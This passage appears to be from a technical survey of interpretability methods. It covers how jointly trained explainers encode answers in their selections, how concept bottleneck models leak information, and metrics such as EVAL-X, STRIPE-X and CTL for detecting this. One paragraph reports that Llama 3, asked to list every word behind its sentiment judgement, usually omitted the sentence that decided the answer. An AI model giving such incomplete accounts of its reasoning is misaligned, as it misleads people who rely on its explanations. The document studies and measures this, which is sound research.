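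$$\max_{\phi,\,\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim q_\phi(s\mid x)}\Big[\log p_\theta\big(y \mid m(x,s)\big) - \lambda\, R(s)\Big],$$

where φ are the selector's weights and θ the predictor's. The first term rewards a high probability for the correct label. The second charges for the parts shown, usually a price of λ for each. There is no separate explanation loss, so both networks train on how well the predictor does.

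L2X shows a fixed number of parts of each input, so it doesn't need a penalty for showing more. INVASE gives each part its own probability of being shown, so the number can vary between inputs. To train the explainer despite these all-or-nothing choices, L2X uses a smooth approximation and INVASE uses a form of reinforcement learning. Systems for text usually add a penalty for gaps between the selected words, so that they form phrases.

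The labels can come from a dataset or from an existing black box being explained. In the second case, the predictor in the pair serves only to evaluate selections, and the black box stays unchanged.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) write in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* that the special advantage of this design is "certification of exclusion", a guarantee that unselected parts of the input contribute nothing to the prediction. This guarantee holds for the predictor but not for the selector and predictor together, because an unselected word can still change the answer by changing which other words the selector shows.

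### A digit from one pixel

Jethani and colleagues trained L2X to classify handwritten digits from a single pixel out of 784. It reached 96.0% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for a network that received the whole image. No single pixel contains enough information to identify digits that accurately. When they gave the same pixels to a separately trained evaluator, its accuracy was 11.4%, about the same as guessing.

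Suppose the input fully determines the label, and there are no more classes than pixels. A selector and predictor trained together can then use a different pixel to stand for each class. The selector works out the class from the full image and shows only that class's pixel, and the predictor learns which class each pixel stands for. This makes the predictions perfect, whatever the pixels' values. Showing more pixels would increase the training penalty without improving the predictions, so the best solution never shows more than one.

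A jointly trained explainer can pass the answer through the explanation even when the label is uncertain. A selector that may show up to two of 784 pixels has 307,721 possible patterns, and each can stand for a different forecast, such as a 70% chance of a 4 and a 30% chance of a 9.

The highlighted pixel is an accurate account of what the predictor received. But the selector did the classifying, and nobody has explained the selector.

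### Features that decide which others matter

A selection that looks sensible can also encode information about a feature it leaves out. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, a heart scan may be the best guide to the outcome. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. Troponin therefore matters for every patient. But a selector can use the troponin value to choose which image to show, and the predictor can learn one rule for heart scans and another for X-rays. Showing troponin as well would add a penalty of λ without improving the prediction, so training favours leaving it out.

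Jethani and colleagues call such inputs control-flow features. They prove that if each branch of the decision uses a different set of other features, the best solution always omits the control-flow features, because the set shown already identifies the branch. A doctor reading the explanation would see a relevant scan but could not tell that a blood test made it relevant.

Jethani and colleagues tested this on artificial data with eleven inputs, where the sign of the eleventh decides which of two formulas produces the label. Across three datasets, L2X included the eleventh input in its explanations 24 to 62% of the time, and INVASE 38 to 47%. In theory, a fully trained explainer and predictor never need to include it. Jethani and colleagues attribute the cases where it was included to incomplete training and to the fixed number of features L2X selects, which can leave room for an extra one.

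Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, found similar rates on almost the same data, about 58% for L2X and 51% for INVASE. They also describe how a selector can use the blank value as a code. Suppose the temperature determines which drinks affect a café's profit, and the system replaces any hidden input with zero. If the selector hides the temperature only on warm days, a zero for temperature means "warm". They prove that a selector and predictor can hide such a feature, without losing accuracy, at least as often as it falls on the more common side of its threshold. In their data that is half the time, close to INVASE's 51%. Overall, INVASE found 83 to 90% of the important features, and it would have found over 99% if it had always shown the eleventh feature.

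### Codes in text

A selector can encode the label in what it shows in many ways. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) gives a simple example, in which the selector shows the first word of a text for one label and the last word for the other. It could also show a full stop for one label and a comma for the other. In one experiment, a selector that also received a predicted label was given a review that compared the look of a beer to swamp water. It picked out a full stop, the word "looks" and two uses of "no".

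The paper's remedy adds a third network, which predicts the label from the words left out. The selector gets more reward when this network predicts badly. The first-word code leaves out nearly all the informative words, so the third network predicts well and the selector loses reward. With this change, the selector chose "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing" for the swamp-water beer.

In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) show how a code can arise even if the data contain no accidental link between punctuation and sentiment. Early in training, the selector may happen to pick full stops more often from positive reviews. The predictor learns to associate full stops with the "positive" label, and the selector then gets a higher reward for picking them from positive reviews.

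The researchers also trained a predictor on a random tenth of each review. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, while a predictor trained on full texts reached about 58% on the same fragments. The higher accuracy didn't carry over to new reviews, so it came largely from memorisation. The fragments were chosen at random and so couldn't encode the answer, but the result shows that a predictor can fit meaningless fragments. When that happens, the training score is already high, and training doesn't push the selector to find better ones.

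Their remedy trains an attacker to find words in each review that make the predictor give the wrong label. For example, if the predictor has learned to read full stops as "positive", the attacker can easily find one in a negative review. The predictor then learns to treat the attacker's words as uninformative. On reviews of beers' appearance, with about a tenth of the words shown, this raised the overlap with human-marked words from 48.8 to 57.8 on a 100-point scale. Gains on the other datasets were mostly smaller. Overlap with people's choices measures plausibility, so it is only indirect evidence that the explainer has stopped passing the answer through the words it selects.

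### Selector and predictor can lock each other in

A pair can also settle on a poor selection without using a code. Yu and colleagues call this interlocking and illustrate it with a two-sentence text in which sentence 1 is more informative. The table gives the loss for each combination (lower is better).

| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector shows sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
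| Selector shows sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

Suppose training starts with both networks on sentence 2, at a loss of 2. If only the selector switches, the loss rises to 10, and if only the predictor switches, it rises to 20.

Gradual change doesn't help. Let p be the probability that the selector shows sentence 1. If these are the only two predictors available, the better one has a loss of

$$\min(20 - 19p,\;\; 2 + 8p).$$

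This loss rises from 2 at p = 0 to about 7.3 at p = 2/3, then falls to 1 at p = 1. Training lowers the loss in small steps, so it stays at p = 0. Yu and colleagues prove that the loss is always concave (arched) in p once the predictor adapts fully to the selector. For any fixed predictor, the average loss is a straight line in p, and taking the lowest of these lines at each p gives a curve that can only bend downwards.

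Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information*, observed a selector narrowing its search in this way. On beer reviews, its selections varied widely at first. After about 100 passes through the data, only about 4% of the selected words changed from one training step to the next, or roughly two words per review. They split the prediction loss for selected words Z into

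$$H_c(Y,\hat Y \mid Z) = H(Y \mid Z) + D_{KL}\big(P(Y\mid Z)\,\|\,P(\hat Y\mid Z)\big).$$

The first term on the right falls as the words become more informative. The second measures how far the predictor is from making the best use of them. The selector trains on the sum, so it can reject more informative words just because the predictor hasn't been trained on them.

Both teams' remedies broaden the predictor's training. Yu and colleagues add a second predictor, used only during training, that receives all the sentences, weighted by their probability of selection. They penalise disagreement between the two predictors. Liu, Deng and colleagues randomly change some of the selected words, so that the predictor also learns from similar selections.

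### A definition of encoding

These codes look different from one another, and for years researchers identified them case by case. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general definition. Let v be a set of parts and $x_v$ their values, and let $E_v$ equal 1 if the explainer selected exactly that set. An explanation is encoding if, for some selections and values that actually occur,

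$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v = a.$$

When an explanation encodes, someone who already has the selected values can learn more about the label from knowing which parts the explainer selected. If an explanation doesn't encode, the selected values contain all the information it gives about the label.

The single pixel fits the definition because almost all of its information about the answer comes from its position rather than its value. The scan chosen by troponin also fits, because the selector's choice of that scan adds information about the outcome beyond what the scan's contents provide.

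Puli and colleagues give an example with three fair bits, a, b and c. The label y equals a with probability 0.9 if c = 1, and equals b with probability 0.9 if c = 0. The explanation shows a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, but never shows c.

Someone who knows which bit the explanation shows can predict y with 90% accuracy by copying that bit. Knowing only that a = 1 allows just 70% accuracy. Half the time c = 1, and y is 1 with probability 0.9. The other half of the time y follows b, which is unknown, so y is 1 with probability 0.5. These average to 0.7. The other 20 percentage points of accuracy come from the choice of bit, which reveals c.

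We can measure the leak in nats. A fair coin toss contains 0.69 nats. Given a alone, the uncertainty about y is 0.61 nats. If the reader also learns whether the explainer chose to show a, the uncertainty is 0.33 nats when it did and 0.69 when it didn't, for an average of 0.51. The choice therefore leaks about 0.10 nats.

### Judging with an evaluator trained separately

One way to test a selection is to hide it and check whether the rest of the input still predicts the label. As Puli and colleagues describe them, ROAR and FRESH both do this with a newly trained model, with ROAR masking the selected parts and FRESH deleting them. By this test, the best explanation is one whose removal leaves the new model with no information about the label.

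The three-bit example gets a perfect score on this test. When c = 1, the explanation shows a and leaves out b and c, which contain no information about y without a. When c = 0, it leaves out a and c, which are equally uninformative. The third network in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* also uses what the selector leaves out. It exposes the first-word code but would miss the code in the three-bit example for the same reason.

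EVAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues introduced, tests the selected values themselves. It trains an evaluator on random selections, showing each part with probability one half regardless of the input. The choice of parts then carries no message, so the evaluator can learn only what the values support. The researchers then give it the explainer's selections and take the average log-probability of the correct label:

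$$\text{EVAL-X} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y \mid x_v = a)\big].$$

Accuracy on the digits shows how much a separate judge matters. REAL-X, a method from the same paper, trains the predictor separately. BASE-X, a control, trains the predictor jointly but otherwise follows the same procedure as REAL-X.

| | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with the EVAL-X evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
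| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Dingeto's independent reconstructor for natural language autoencoders relies on the same principle, that a judge not trained with the explainer can't have learned its private code.

The evaluator has to work for every possible selection of inputs, and the number of selections doubles with each added input. For the eleven-input data, Jethani and colleagues could check EVAL-X by training a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible selections. EVAL-X's scores were slightly too low, but they ranked the methods in nearly the same order. Nobody could train a separate model for every subset of 784 pixels.

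### A short explanation can score well by encoding

A more basic limit of EVAL-X is that an explanation that encodes may still score higher than one that doesn't. Puli and colleagues prove only that an explanation with the best possible score never encodes. The table gives the scores for the three bits.

| What the explanation shows | EVAL-X score | Leak (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| c, always | −0.69 | 0 |
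| a, always | −0.61 | 0 |
| a if c = 1, otherwise b | −0.44 | 0.10 |
| c, plus a if c = 1 and b if c = 0 | −0.33 | 0 |

The best explanation shows two bits and leaves out nothing relevant. If the designer allows only one bit, the encoding explanation scores highest. Designers often set tight limits because people find short explanations easier to read.

REAL-X has the same weakness. Like EVAL-X, it trains its predictor on random selections, so the predictor can't learn a code. It then trains the selector to suit that predictor. On the eleven-input data, REAL-X always showed the control-flow feature. But the selector still incurs a penalty λ for each part it includes. With the three bits, adding c to the explanation improves the score by 0.12 before the penalty, so the selector scores better by leaving c out once λ exceeds 0.12. Under joint training, it scores better by leaving c out at any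 λ above zero, because the predictor can recover c from the choice of bit. Training the predictor separately therefore discourages this kind of encoding but doesn't rule it out.

Puli and colleagues confirmed this by limiting REAL-X to a single part. Its selections matched the encoding explanation on at least 80% of inputs in simulated data like the three bits, and on every input in a similar image task.

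If a predictor is much more accurate on the selector's choices than its probabilities imply, the choices may contain information that the selected values don't. Checking for this gap requires no extra model. In the three-bit example, REAL-X's predictor gives its answer a probability of 70% but is right 90% of the time.

REAL-X is also hard to use on text. Liu, Deng and colleagues found that a predictor trained on completely random selections of words was ineffective, because most such selections contain very little information about the label.

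### Replacing hidden parts with ordinary values

Ellinson and colleagues keep joint training but remove the blank value. Their method, Hide&Seek, replaces each hidden feature with a random draw from the values that feature takes in the data. A hidden temperature then looks like any other temperature. The method also mixes the real and random values instead of choosing between them:

$$z_j = m_j x_j + (1-m_j)\,\hat x_j,$$

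where $x_j$ is the real value, $\hat x_j$ the random one and $m_j$ a number between 0 and 1. Backpropagation can pass through this mixture, so training is fast. On the artificial data, a typical run took 5 seconds, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE. The price on selection starts near zero and grows during training, so that the pair learns to predict before it learns to be brief.

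In the median run, Hide&Seek showed the eleventh input every time. It still did so over 99% of the time when the inputs were strongly correlated. A harder test used credit-card records, with the customer's age as the deciding feature. Hide&Seek found 87 to 96% of the important features and REAL-X found 48 to 79%, but 28 to 39% of the features Hide&Seek selected were irrelevant.

Random replacement makes a code harder, but not impossible, to learn. Ellinson and colleagues draw each replacement independently of the other features, which can produce combinations that never occur in real data, such as a small child with a mortgage. A predictor could in principle learn to recognise such combinations. A high enough penalty for selecting features would also still push the selector to leave out a deciding feature, as it does with REAL-X.

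### Penalising the leak directly

Puli and colleagues correct EVAL-X by subtracting the leak. Their score is

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[I(E_v;\, y \mid x_v = a)\big],$$

where I is mutual information, the quantity that came to 0.10 nats in the three-bit example. At α = 20, the value they used in all their experiments, the encoding explanation falls from −0.44 to about −2.5, well below both honest one-bit explanations.

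If the estimates are accurate, a score below that of guessing from the label's overall frequency indicates encoding, because an explanation that doesn't encode can't score that low. This threshold is −0.69 when two labels are equally common.

To estimate the leak, the researchers train a model to predict from the selected values whether the explainer would choose those parts, once with the label and once without it. If the label improves the prediction, the choice contains information about the label.

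They tested the scores on images made of four patches. The colour of one patch determined which of two animal photographs decided the label, "dog" or "not dog". Higher is better for all three scores.

| What the explanation shows | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the photograph that counts | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| The same photograph every time | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
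| Only the photograph that counts | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| A patch whose position encodes the label | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

ROAR gave the explanation that hid the colour the same score as the best one. EVAL-X ranked the colour-hiding explanation below the best one but above the non-encoding explanation that always showed the same photograph. Only STRIPE-X ranked both encoding explanations last.

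The choice of α still requires judgment. For any encoding explanation and any honest one, some α ranks them correctly, but no single value is guaranteed to work for every pair. If α is too small, some encoding explanations will score well, and if it is too large, small errors in estimating the leak will ruin the scores of honest ones. An explanation can also rank above encoding ones and still be useless, because one that always shows the same irrelevant input never encodes.

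### Chest X-rays and a language model

Jethani and colleagues also tested their methods on 5,600 chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. The four methods' own predictors all had 74 to 75% accuracy. But when EVAL-X evaluated the methods' selections, accuracy was 70% for REAL-X and 52 to 54% for the others.

Two radiologists then examined the selections for 50 X-rays, shown in random order, and ranked the methods by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. The average ranks, where 1 is best, were 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. Doctors' opinions are normally evidence only of plausibility, but this result is more convincing because tests with the evaluator had also shown that most of the other methods' accuracy didn't come from the regions they selected.

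Encoding doesn't require joint training. Puli and colleagues asked Llama 3, a general-purpose language model, to judge the sentiment of invented film reviews and list every word it had relied on. Each review used one adjective for the reviewer's day and another for the film. A second sentence either ended the review or gave an instruction to swap the adjectives, so it determined which adjective counted, as c does in the three-bit example.

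In over 70% of cases, Llama listed the adjective that described the film but left out the second sentence. For one review, it listed only "hollow". When the researchers changed the second sentence so that the other adjective described the film, it listed only "resplendent". The explanations scored −2.78 on STRIPE-X, far below the −0.69 threshold. Puli and colleagues warn that a smaller model trained on such explanations could learn to ignore the words that decide the answer. They tested one prompt on artificial reviews, so the rate may differ elsewhere, but the result shows that telling a model to list everything relevant isn't enough to prevent encoding.

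## Do trained-in concepts mean what their labels say?

A concept bottleneck always shows the same list of named concepts, each with a number, so it can't encode the answer in its choice of what to show, as a selector can with words or pixels. But training only requires each number to predict its concept, so the number can also contain other information, including the answer.

### Predicting through named concepts

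In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) turned ordinary networks into concept bottlenecks by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept. The part before this layer, g, turns the input into concept values. The part after it, the head f, predicts the final answer from those values alone. Training requires examples for which people have labelled both the concepts and the final answer. One network graded arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs. Another identified 200 bird species from 112 attributes such as wing colour.

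There are three ways to train the two parts:

- In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts, and f separately learns to predict the label from the true concepts that people supplied.
- In sequential training, g learns the concepts first and then stays fixed while f learns from g's predictions.
- In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising $L_{task} + \lambda L_{concept}$.

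The joint loss is the co-training loss from the start of the discussion, with concept error as the explanation loss. As λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training, in which the label can't influence the concepts.

The table gives the errors. Knee errors are root mean squared errors. An ordinary network has no concept layer, so its concept errors come from linear probes trained on its activations.

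| | Independent | Sequential | Joint | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee grade | 0.435 | 0.418 | 0.418 | 0.441 |
| Knee concepts | 0.529 | 0.527 | 0.543 | 0.680 (probe) |
| Bird species | 24.0% | 24.3% | 19.9% | 17.5% |
| Bird concepts | 3.4% | 3.4% | 3.1% | 9.3% (probe) |

Training the concepts in made them much easier to read than recovering them afterwards, with little or no loss of accuracy on the knee task and some loss on the bird task. When the researchers pasted each bird species onto its own type of background and then shuffled the backgrounds for testing, the joint model's error was 48%, compared with 63% for the ordinary network.

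A user can also correct a concept and let the head recompute the answer. Koh and colleagues simulated an expert by replacing predicted concepts with the true ones. In the knee task, correcting two concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was the most accurate once all ten concepts were correct, since its head had learned from true concepts. But a joint model with λ set to only 0.01 became slightly less accurate when its concepts were corrected.

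The researchers acknowledge that the bird results are optimistic. They used a majority vote to give every bird of a species the same attributes, so each correction gave the head information about what is typical of the species as well as what the individual bird looked like.

### How 0.99 and 0.60 can both mean "present"

Suppose a model has to distinguish crows from blackbirds, which are equally common in its data, and its only concept is "black wings". Both species have black wings, so the presence of the concept can't distinguish them. The model reports 0.99 for crows and 0.60 for blackbirds. Both scores are above 0.5, so a reader sees "present" for every bird and concept accuracy is 100%. But a head with a cut-off at 0.8 can use the scores to identify every bird correctly. This is leakage, and it resembles a selector's encoding, except that the code is in a number instead of a position.

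Joint training rewards this leakage. The usual loss for a concept that is present is minus the natural logarithm of the reported value, which is 0.01 for 0.99 and 0.51 for 0.60. Reporting 0.60 instead of 0.99 for blackbirds therefore raises the average concept loss by 0.25. But the code lets the head distinguish the two species, so the task loss can fall from 0.69, the loss for guessing between them, almost to zero. Leaking lowers the total loss whenever 0.25λ is less than 0.69, or λ is below about 2.8. A subtler code, with 0.99 for crows and 0.95 for blackbirds, raises the average concept loss by only 0.02, so it lowers the total loss at any λ below about 34.

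Suppose a blackbird photographed in poor light gets 0.40. The model is wrong about the wings but still predicts the correct species, because 0.40 is below the cut-off. When a user who can see the black wings sets the concept to 1, the head changes its answer to "crow", so entering a true fact makes the prediction worse.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information that the exact values give about the label beyond what the rounded values give:

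$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y\mid c) - H(y\mid \hat c, c).$$

Here $\hat c$ is the exact value, c is the rounded value and H is the remaining uncertainty. For the two birds, the difference is 0.69 − 0 = 0.69 nats, so the entire answer leaks. Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 before it reaches the head (a "hard" bottleneck) removes this leak, and the model is then right half the time.

### Does joint training leak more?

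In principle, the training method should affect whether concepts mean what their labels say, because only joint training lets the task label shape the concept values. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) tested this with models that had a single concept. The jointly trained model predicted the task label better than the true concept allowed, while independently and sequentially trained models did about as well as a head given the true concept.

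Sequential models can also leak. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained one to classify handwritten digits as odd or even from two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always absent and the head should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The predicted probability that a digit is a 4 depends on how much it resembles a 4, and a head can learn which degrees of resemblance go with odd digits.

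Joint training can add much more unlabeled information to the concept values when a concept is missing. In another experiment, the label depended on whether at least two of three independent quantities were positive, but the model had concepts for only two. A network given the true values of those two reached an AUC of 0.875, the highest possible without the third. The joint model reached 0.999, so its two concept values must have contained information about the third quantity. Adding a spare unit for the missing concept didn't help, because the unit didn't reliably learn it and the named concepts still contained information about it.

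Joint training therefore rewards leakage. Sequential training doesn't, but the head can still learn to use any extra information in the concept scores, so using a sequential model with soft scores doesn't prevent leakage by itself. Independent training can leave the same information in the scores, but the head is trained only on true concepts and so doesn't learn to use it. The difference among these methods should be largest when λ is low and the concepts don't determine the label.

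### Two scores for leakage

Concept accuracy can't detect leakage, as the crow example shows. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose two scores based on mutual information. Concepts-task leakage (CTL) measures how much more a predicted concept reveals about the label than the true concept does:

$$CTL_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

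Interconcept leakage (ICL) measures how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than the true ones do. Let N(a, b) be the mutual information of a and b divided by the geometric mean of their entropies. Then

$$ICL_{ij} = \max\big(0,\; N(\hat c_i, \hat c_j) - N(c_i, c_j)\big).$$

Both scores are averaged over the model's concepts and run from 0 to 1. The "black wings" concept has a CTL of 1, because the predicted value reveals the species completely and the true value reveals nothing about it.

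Pairs of models that look identical on ordinary measures show most clearly why such scores are needed. In the table, "raw scores" are concept outputs before the network converts them to probabilities. The last column shows how far the model's accuracy, with every concept set to its true value, falls below that of a head trained on true concepts.

| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Shortfall after correction |
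|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy (tables of numbers) | Probabilities, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
| | Raw scores, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30 points |
| 3dshapes (drawn scenes) | Probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| | Probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67 points |

Both models trained on the drawn scenes got everything right, but one dropped to about 33% accuracy when Parisini and colleagues replaced the concept values with the true ones. Concepts-task leakage (CTL) and interconcept leakage (ICL) scores were clearly higher for the leakier model in each pair.

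Across eight versions of five datasets, the correlation between CTL and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and was always statistically significant. ICL's correlations were usually a little weaker, and significant on five of the eight. The correlation for an older measure, the oracle impurity score, was significant on three. CTL is therefore a useful warning sign, but it doesn't predict the size of the shortfall precisely. On photographs of skin lesions, where its correlation was 0.49, it accounted for only about a quarter of the variation between models.

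A low score can also have a bad cause. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a set of artificial benchmarks for concept models, reports a CTL of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck and 0.002 for an energy-based one. The energy-based model's score is low because, as the paper explains, it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts.

### What makes a model leak

Parisini and colleagues used the scores to test four causes.

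Weak concept supervision is the simplest explanation for the leakage. Leakage fell as λ rose but levelled off above zero, which is consistent with the subtler bird code. At λ = 10 and above, some models failed to learn the task, and leakage sometimes rose again.

Leakage also increases when the concept format can hold more information than the labels need. People label most concepts as present or absent, but a probability can hold some extra information, and an unbounded raw score can hold more. Models that passed raw scores to the head leaked more than those that passed probabilities, even at high λ. In the original bird experiments, when Koh and colleagues gave the joint model's head probabilities instead of raw scores, its error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, but corrections worked better. Reduced leakage may explain this result. Koh and colleagues suspected that probabilities made training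 harder, but losing leaked information would also raise the error.

Missing concepts increased leakage in 14 of the 15 kinds of model tested. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts, so the model may store information about the spread in the number for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then also erases that information.

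The fourth cause is a head that is too simple. A linear head can only add up concepts. If the label depends on two concepts occurring together, the network can output a slightly higher value for the first whenever the second is present, which gives the head the interaction it can't compute. An overly simple head raised leakage in 7 of 9 kinds of model. Designers choose linear heads because people can read them, but that choice can make the concepts fed into the head harder to interpret.

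### Concept embedding models

Concept embedding models give each concept a pair of vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent". The model predicts how likely the concept is, mixes the two vectors in that proportion and passes the mixture to the head. Training randomly replaces some predicted probabilities with the true values, so that the model learns to respond to corrections. These models often match the accuracy of ordinary networks even with few concepts.

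Parisini and colleagues found that leakage explains much of this success. Training checks the probability but not the contents of the vectors, and the vectors clustered by final label. Task accuracy rose with how much information the vectors contained about the label, not with concept accuracy. Earlier researchers had removed up to 90% of the bird concepts with almost no effect on accuracy, which is hard to explain if the model reasons from the concepts. Stronger concept supervision increased leakage between concepts, unlike in ordinary bottlenecks.

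Concept embedding models usually respond well to corrections, but this is weak evidence about what their concepts mean. On two of five datasets, the vector for a concept's true state contained more information about the label than the vector for its false state. A user who enters the right value therefore switches the model to the more informative vector, and the prediction improves partly for a reason unrelated to the concept. The researchers conclude that these models may be unsuitable for high-risk uses.

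They advise designers to train several heads, from linear to complex, on the true concepts before building a bottleneck. If a complex head succeeds where a linear one fails, the linear one will encourage leakage. If every head does badly, the concepts are incomplete, and a designer who can't get more of them should consider abandoning the approach for that task. The next step is to choose a format no richer than the labels and use CTL and ICL to find the range of λ where leakage is lowest. A hard bottleneck avoids leakage but is less accurate when concepts are missing.

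### What it costs to remove the leak

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the loss, which requires each unit to contain all the information about its concept but allows it to contain other information too. They add a penalty that makes each unit's value predictable from its concept label. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the value towards 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. Crows and blackbirds would both be pulled towards 3, so the unit's value would no longer distinguish them.

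On a task where the concepts carried little information about the label (naming an object's shape from its other properties), an ordinary bottleneck was 99.9% accurate, but accuracy fell to 24.9% with the strongest penalty. Nearly all of the ordinary bottleneck's success had come from information outside its concepts, so a reader could not have told from the concepts why it was right. On birds, where the concepts are informative, the strongest penalty lowered accuracy from 77.6% to 73.5%, and the weakest didn't lower it. Weak and medium penalties also gave the best results when concepts were corrected, whereas correcting many concepts in an ordinary bottleneck sometimes increased its error.

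### Is some leakage worth keeping?

Most real tasks lack a complete list of concepts, and a model that uses only an incomplete list will often be wrong. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that designers should accept leakage in this case and control where it goes. He kept 22 of the 112 bird concepts and trained a hybrid model, whose head also receives 500 units with no names. An additional loss measures the task error after every named concept has its true value:

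$$L_{int} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_{task}(f(c, z),\, y)\big],$$

where c stands for the true concepts and z for the unnamed units. The head therefore practises on corrected concepts.

This model was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for an independent bottleneck, and it improved when corrected. It also seemed to use the concepts much as the independent model did. On average, 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species matched the independent model's, compared with 4.5 between two independent models from different random starts. Without the additional loss, the overlap was 2.0.

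Espinosa Zarlenga adds that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. This confuses the prediction with the true label, which such a model can't explain. Its concepts do account for everything its head did, whereas the hybrid's don't, since the unnamed units presumably supply much of the extra accuracy. People who mainly want accurate predictions they can correct have good reason to prefer the hybrid, but an auditor who needs to know why it chose a species won't get a full explanation from its concepts.

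Corrections are also less safe than these results suggest. Users rarely check every concept, and the additional loss only covers the case where all of them are right. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, studied what happens when only some concepts are corrected in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026). Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for harmless leakage are that the unnamed units contain whatever the concepts lack, and that information about each concept stays in its own unit. The team proved that correcting concepts can still raise the loss by any amount when the second condition holds exactly and the first very nearly does.

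They then trained hybrid models on sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. After training with Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, correcting every concept helped slightly on average, but in 91.2% of the orders the average loss at some point rose above its level with no corrections. Training with another loss, which penalises any single correction that makes things worse, reduced this to 51.4% and left accuracy at about 78%. These percentages of orders include even tiny increases. The worst increase averaged 0.0054 with the first loss and 0.0004 with the second, so most users would probably not notice.

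Correcting only some of a model's concepts can make its answer wrong even when no concept leaks. Suppose two concepts mean exactly what their labels say, and a head predicts whether they match. Both are present, but the model predicts that both are absent, so the head's answer, "match", is right. Correcting one concept makes the answer wrong, and correcting the other as well makes it right again.

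### Concepts without labels

Self-explaining neural networks, an earlier design, do not use concept labels. They add up learned attributes using weights computed from the same input. *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues, 2021) describes the attributes and weights as being trained together, with a stability loss that keeps the weights similar for similar inputs. After training, people name the concepts by looking at the inputs that activate them most.

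A self-explaining network's concepts have no labels during training that they could fail to match. The design also doesn't make familiar concepts easier to find. When Koh and colleagues trained probes to recover doctors' concepts from networks trained on knee X-rays, the error was 0.676 for a self-explaining network and 0.680 for an ordinary one.

### Fitting a bottleneck to a finished network

Few datasets come with concept labels, and retraining a large network takes a lot of compute. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) therefore adds the bottleneck to a trained network and keeps the original weights fixed. For each concept, a designer collects examples with and without it, averages the activations of each group and takes the difference as the concept's direction. The weights of a linear probe can also serve as the direction. The concept's score for a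 new input is how far the input's activation points in that direction, and a new head learns to predict the input's label from the scores. The examples can come from another dataset, and a model that connects images with text can supply directions from written descriptions alone.

The method has the same trouble with missing concepts. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports that post-hoc bottlenecks are often much less accurate than ordinary networks unless the head gets an additional channel that people can't interpret. In one version, described in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), that channel is the original activation, placed alongside the concept scores, so the head can ignore the concepts altogether.

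Leakage is another shared problem. Parisini and colleagues point out that bottlenecks built from image-and-text models are trained sequentially, so they can leak as other sequential models do. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shows that replacing the concept directions with random ones still produces competitive accuracy. Accuracy is therefore not evidence that the concepts mean anything, because enough random directions preserve most of what the activations contain, and a head can learn from them regardless of their labels.

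Borrowing concepts can also introduce errors, because a direction learned from one kind of image may not pick out the same concept in another, and models that label images automatically make systematic mistakes, which the directions then reproduce. A fixed network may also not represent a concept in a way that a linear direction can capture, as the higher probe errors on birds and knees suggest. Joint training can fix this by changing the network. The new head replaces the original one, so the concept scores explain the converted model rather than the original.

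## Can a large language model be trained to route its predictions through named concepts?

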